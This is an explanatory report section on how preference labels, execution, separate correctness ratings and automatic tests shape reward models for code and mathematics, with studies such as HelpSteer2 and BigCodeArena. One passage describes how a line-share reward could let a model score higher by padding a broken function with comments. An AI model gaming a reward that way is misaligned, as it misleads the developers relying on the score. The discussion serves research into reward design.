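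The model learned more about correctness from Reddit votes than from Quora votes, at least by the first measure, but less about what Arena users like. Switching from one set of human labels to another can therefore make a model better at judging correctness but worse at predicting preferences.

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on three preference datasets without forum votes. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on MATH pairs was 71.0% after training on about 7,000 human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer2, 71.8% with 100,000 GPT-4-labeled pairs from UltraFeedback, and 79.0% with 800,000 pairs from a mixture called RLHFlow. The HelpSteer2 result is remarkable for so few general labels. It is the lowest of the three, but this doesn't show that human labels are the least informative, because HelpSteer2 is less than a hundredth of the size of the RLHFlow set.

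(The scores for Python exercises are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues adjusted them for length and formatting by fitting weights to the test pairs. If the shorter program is right in about 69% of those pairs, the adjustment alone could produce a score close to 70%, and HelpSteer2 led to 72.2%. On MATH, length gives no such help.)

A larger base model, with 72 billion parameters, did not improve the result for HelpSteer2; its accuracy on MATH was 69.9%. When the researchers trained this model on StackExchange votes first and then on the same 7,000 labels, accuracy rose to 77.2%. Evidently, the small set of labels alone had not been enough to bring out the model's ability to distinguish right from wrong solutions. Training on the votes first helped less when the 800,000 RLHFlow pairs replaced the HelpSteer2 labels, and it slightly lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics, from 87.8%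 to 86.2%.

### What a reward model's errors reveal about its labels

These results make it risky to judge labels by the reward model trained on them. Training on readability alone produced 76.6%, so a high score doesn't establish that annotators followed correctness. A low score can also have causes other than annotators ignoring correctness. The base model may have been too small to use the information, as with the smallest version of WorldPM. The test may contain material that the training data lacked, such as code for a reward model trained on HelpSteer2. It may also include pairs on which a cue like length is misleading.

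A reward model's bias is not a reliable measure of its annotators' bias. WorldPM's reward models relied on length more than the voters did. A reward model can also become biased toward longer answers without human labels. Starling-RM-34B learned from rankings by an AI model, and it agreed with Arena users on 63% of all votes but only 39% of the votes in which they chose the shorter answer.

The pattern of a reward model's errors is more informative than its overall score. Suppose a model scores a correct median function above a buggy one when both have comments or neither does, but scores the buggy one higher when only it has comments. Training has given comments too much weight. The base model is not too weak, since the reward model can evidently recognise the bug. Annotators may have rewarded comments directly, or commented answers may have been correct more often in the training data.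 A developer could distinguish these causes by checking the labels on pairs where both answers pass the tests and only one has comments. If annotators chose the commented answer in only half of those pairs, they had no general preference for comments, and the extra weight probably came from which pairs were chosen for the training data.

To measure how much correctness information preference labels lose, a researcher would have to label the same mixed pairs twice, once by human preference and once by test results, and train the same base model on each set. Neither Themis nor WorldPM includes this experiment. If the reward model trained on preferences reached the accuracy of the one trained on test results as the number of pairs grew, the annotators' errors would have been mostly random. If it levelled off at a lower accuracy, the remaining gap would be systematic, because the same base model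 would have learned more from the same pairs when they were labelled by test results.

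## Ways to put more correctness information into the labels

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove systematic errors. Reducing them requires evidence about correctness that annotators lacked or didn't use. To help people judge answers, developers can recruit specialist annotators, provide critiques written by models, train models to write legible solutions, or make code easier to run. They can also ask about correctness separately from preference, or check correctness automatically and ask people about the rest.

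### Showing what the code does

An annotator who could run the code may not bother, because reading it is quicker. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested an editor that makes running code almost effortless by showing the computed values beside each line and updating them as the user types. Given the list `[1, 3, 5, 7]` and Answer B, the wrong median function, the editor would show that `middle` is 2 and that the function returns 5, without a print statement.

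Seventeen programmers, mostly students, took part. Eight used live programming, and the other nine had the same editor with a button that ran the code and printed its output. For each of two tasks, they had ten minutes to produce a working solution with the help of five suggestions from a model. One task was to find the most common two-letter sequence in a string, with ties resolved alphabetically, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

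In the first task, three people submitted a wrong solution without recognising the error. In the second, three ran out of time before working out which suggestions were correct. All six failures occurred in the group without live programming. Neither result is statistically significant, because a split this uneven would occur about 21% of the time on each task even if live programming made no difference.

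The six failures came from five people, since one person failed both tasks. So five of the nine people without live programming failed at least once, and none of the eight people with it did. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time, but this calculation combines two kinds of failure after the fact, so it is more a reason to run a larger study than a finding. Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that live programming leads to more accurate judgements, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

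Of the three people who submitted a wrong solution, one never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the string provided and didn't notice that two sequences were tied. One of them gave the comments as a key reason for choosing that suggestion. According to its opening comment, the code resolved ties alphabetically, but it did not. Of the eight people with live programming, five noticed the tie by looking at the intermediate values.

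Both groups could run code, so the study measures the benefit of making execution more convenient rather than of execution itself. Live programming also requires a complete program and an input that exposes the error.

### Votes on running programs

BigCodeArena (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, *BIGCODEARENA*, 2025) is a public site that adds execution to preference labelling on a much larger scale. A user makes a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site runs both programs and shows the results side by side. The user can click through a web page, play a game, or edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The site holds back the results until both programs have finished, so that the faster model gains no advantage.

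In five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had run. They did not compare these votes with votes from people who hadn't run the code.

They did make such a comparison for language models acting as judges. Each of 15 models predicted the votes twice, once from the conversation alone and once with execution results such as error logs and screenshots. The models could choose either answer or a tie, so random guessing would match a third of the votes. GPT-4o's agreement with the votes rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Twelve other models also improved, but two got worse, including InternVL3-78B, which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

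This experiment doesn't measure how much execution improves human labels. The voters had seen the programs run, so giving a model the same results should make its choices more like theirs, whether they voted for correctness or appearance. To measure the effect on people, researchers would have to give the same mixed pairs to two randomly chosen groups of annotators and let only one group run the code.

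There is some evidence that the votes are consistent. Two experienced programmers reviewed 470 of the conversations, running all the code and spending up to ten minutes on each comparison. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. These rates are higher than the 70% agreement between engineers and Arena users on coding chats, but the 70% figure came from 30 examples and different tasks. Agreement also isn't evidence of accuracy, since people who see the same attractive web page may agree about it without having tested it.

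Users seem to test programs only briefly. On the site, 72% of recorded interactions with graphical programs lasted 30 seconds or less, though some users presumably also spent time reading the code. In one example, a user checked that an event planner worked by entering a date, a time and a video link, then complained that it looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. Running a program makes both its behaviour and its appearance easier to judge, but appearance takes less time to judge.

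Model rankings are also a reason for caution. BigCodeArena's ranking correlated at 0.68 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's coding votes, but at only 0.43 with the ranking from BigCodeBench, which scores Python programs by running tests. If execution had made users vote mainly for correctness, one might expect a closer match with BigCodeBench. However, the rankings covered at most ten models, and many of BigCodeArena's users wanted web pages or games, which BigCodeBench does not test.

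If the models' example for a request like the median function used only a list of odd length, the user would have to edit the code to find the error.

### Asking about correctness separately

Running the code does not change the preference label when annotators notice an error and prefer the answer anyway, but a separate question about correctness can record the error they noticed.

Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, asked ten students, from beginners to experts, to mark the erroneous lines in programs written by language models. They combined the marks with a formula that gives more weight to reliable annotators. If annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is 1 when they call a line correct and −1 when they call it wrong, then

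$$P(\text{line is correct}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \epsilon_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Big).$$

The formula assumes that a line is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone looks at it, that annotators err independently, and that each annotator is equally accurate on right and wrong lines. The researchers estimated $p_i$ using 19 initial questions whose answers they already knew.

Suppose two annotators who are right 90% of the time mark the last line of Answer B as wrong, while three who are right 60% of the time accept it. A simple majority would accept the line, but the formula gives it only a 4% chance of being correct. NVIDIA's filtering would probably have discarded the two more accurate annotators for disagreeing with the rest.

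The advantage may not last beyond the initial questions, because the system then keeps adjusting $p_i$ according to whether the annotator agrees with the group's combined answer. If the group outvotes an annotator who found a bug that everyone else missed, the system will give that annotator less weight.

The way the marks become a reward could also let a model earn more by adding comments to a broken function. A program's score is the share of its lines that the group considers correct, and reinforcement learning uses this score directly, without a reward model. Answer B has eight nonblank lines and only the last is wrong, so it would score 7/8 if comments and documentation count as lines. Without them it would have four lines and score 3/4.

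Wong and Tan trained 17 models in this way and tested them on two Python benchmarks. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by about 0.2 percentage points on average, which they describe as a significant impact. But only eight of the models improved on one benchmark and nine on the other, and InCoder-6B alone accounted for more than half of the total gain on both. Without it, the average gain is less than 0.1 points. The researchers note that they had little feedback to train on. They did not compare their weighting with a simple majority vote, so the experiment can't show whether the weighting helped.

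### When the two ratings nearly coincide

Asking annotators to rate correctness separately adds information only if they don't simply repeat their helpfulness rating. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each of 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on correctness, helpfulness and three other qualities. Correctness and helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.943, compared with 0.853 in the original HelpSteer data. Verbosity, one of the other qualities, correlated with helpfulness at only 0.06.

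One explanation is that annotators cared mainly about correctness. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the answers were coherent by then, so factual accuracy determined which were more helpful. Some of the increase could also come from using several annotators per answer instead of one, because averaging reduces random error.

But part of the correlation probably comes from the same person giving both ratings. Two annotators' correctness ratings had an agreement score (weighted kappa) of 0.79, and the figure for helpfulness was almost the same. If we treat these scores as correlations, the reliability of an average of three ratings is

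$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92.$$

If annotators' errors on the two questions were independent, the correlation between the averages could not exceed about 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. The observed correlation is 0.943, so some errors probably affected both ratings. For example, an annotator who was impressed by an answer may have rated it too highly on both. This is only a rough check, since kappa is not exactly a correlation and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

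Annotators also gave a single rating for "correctness/completeness", so an accurate answer that left something out could receive the same rating as a complete answer with a mistake. The guidelines included separate boxes for incorrect and missing information, and a question about how confident annotators were in their correctness rating. The box for incorrect information might be more useful than the rating for training a reward model to recognise errors.

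Separate ratings give developers more control because they can change how much each rating counts without collecting new labels. NVIDIA trained reward models to predict all five ratings and then chose how to combine them. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the best weights on a reward model benchmark were 0.8 for correctness, 0.65 for helpfulness and −0.4 for verbosity. Choosing weights on the benchmark itself will somewhat inflate the benchmark score.

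HelpSteer2 has no coding prompts, so it can't show how well a separate question about correctness works for code. Such a question also can't help an annotator who misses the bug in Answer B, since they would rate the function highly for correctness too. To keep one judgement from influencing the other, annotators should probably judge correctness before they see any question about preference, or different people should answer the two questions.

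### Letting a check decide

Where a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker exists, a developer can use it to determine correctness and ask people only about other qualities. According to Paul and colleagues, developers who train models to write code generally avoid reward models and instead use rewards from running the code.

The check can also save annotators' time. In the earlier example, where each answer was correct with probability 0.7, the tests could be used to label the 42% of pairs in which only one answer passes. In another 49%, both answers pass, and people can compare them for clarity or style without looking for bugs. In the remaining 9%, both answers fail, and a developer might discard these pairs.

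If a model needs a single reward, the developer has to combine the two sources. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add them:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y).$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, $a_i$ is the result of check $i$, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that apply to the prompt $x$. A language model selects the checks, and the researchers set all the weights to 1.

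They used two kinds of check. One compares the factual claims in two answers and judges which are true. The other writes and runs a short program to test whether an answer follows instructions about things like length or format. Neither tests code or looks up the answer to a mathematics problem. With GPT-4o mini performing the checks, accuracy on the harder chat pairs in RM-Bench rose from 34.6% to 60.2%. On pairs where the worse answer broke exactly one of the user's instructions, it rose from 59.5% to 78.0%.

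So adding checks can correct a reward model that does worse than chance by itself. But the factual check relies on a language model's knowledge, so it can be wrong. Giving it a search engine lowered accuracy on a test of factual knowledge from 68.2% to 60.7%, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material. A check can also add noise where it isn't needed. Removing the instruction check raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 74.7%.

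The ranking depends on how much weight the tests get relative to the preference score. When 70% of annotators preferred Answer B, its score was about 0.85 higher than Answer A's, so adding 1 point for passing the tests puts Answer A ahead by 0.15. But if 80% prefer Answer B, the gap is 1.39, and Answer B still scores higher even though its function is wrong. A developer who wants correctness to come first could give the tests a much larger weight, or use the preference score only to choose between answers with the same test result. Under either rule, the model would get no credit for a readable program that fails one rare case and takes a minute to fix.

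### Work without an automatic check

Much programming work has no test suite, and writing one can be difficult. Paul and colleagues explain that running tests requires code that works without the rest of its project, and such code is rare in real software. This requirement also excludes most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, whose compilers process whole modules. Even when tests can run, they usually contain only well-formed inputs, so they may miss a program that mishandles input it should reject.

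Developers can ask a model to write the missing tests, but they then need to know whether the tests are right. Some methods rely on agreement between the model's programs and its tests. If most of the model's median functions contain the same error as Answer B, such a method might accept 5 as the expected result for `[1, 3, 5, 7]`, and the tests would then reject the correct function.

The requests on BigCodeArena give a rough idea of how much judging people would still have to do. About 63% concerned web design, games, creative coding or diagrams. A test can check whether a button responds or a game starts, but not whether the result is what the user had in mind. The other 37% concerned problem solving and scientific computing, where tests are more useful. The site probably attracts more visual requests than a typical coding assistant, because its main feature is displaying the results.

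In mathematics, answer keys don't cover the reasoning, and proof checkers work only on formal proofs. Even with a formal proof, a person may have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Explanations, hints for students and informal proofs still need a human judge or a model acting as one.

### Errors in tests and answer keys

Even carefully prepared checks contain many errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. It found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is presumably lower for the other problems, but the flawed ones already found make up about 16% of the full set. In another audit that year, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken.

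Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. Epoch AI, a research institute, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its difficult FrontierMath benchmark, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). People prepared these benchmarks specifically to measure frontier models, so the larger and less closely examined collections that developers use for training may well be no better.

A faulty check affects training in the same way as a bias shared among annotators. If a test suite for the median is written to require the higher of the two middle values, it will reject Answer A and accept Answer B every time it runs. A preference label from a programmer who has read the request carefully would be more accurate.

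Human labels may be useful even where tests exist, because they can help developers find the tests' errors. Suppose the tests are wrong on 5% of pairs, annotators are wrong on 15%, and their errors are independent. The tests and annotators will disagree on 18.5% of pairs, and the tests will be wrong in about 23% of these disagreements. A developer who reviewed only the disagreements would find 85% of the tests' errors.

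In practice, however, the errors of annotators and test suites are not always independent. When tests require something the user never asked for, an annotator has no reason to make the same mistake, so a review of disagreements should find many tests that reject correct programs. It would be worse at finding tests that accept wrong programs. The students in Wen's study mostly tried simple inputs, so a program that fails only on unusual inputs could pass both their tests and an incomplete suite.
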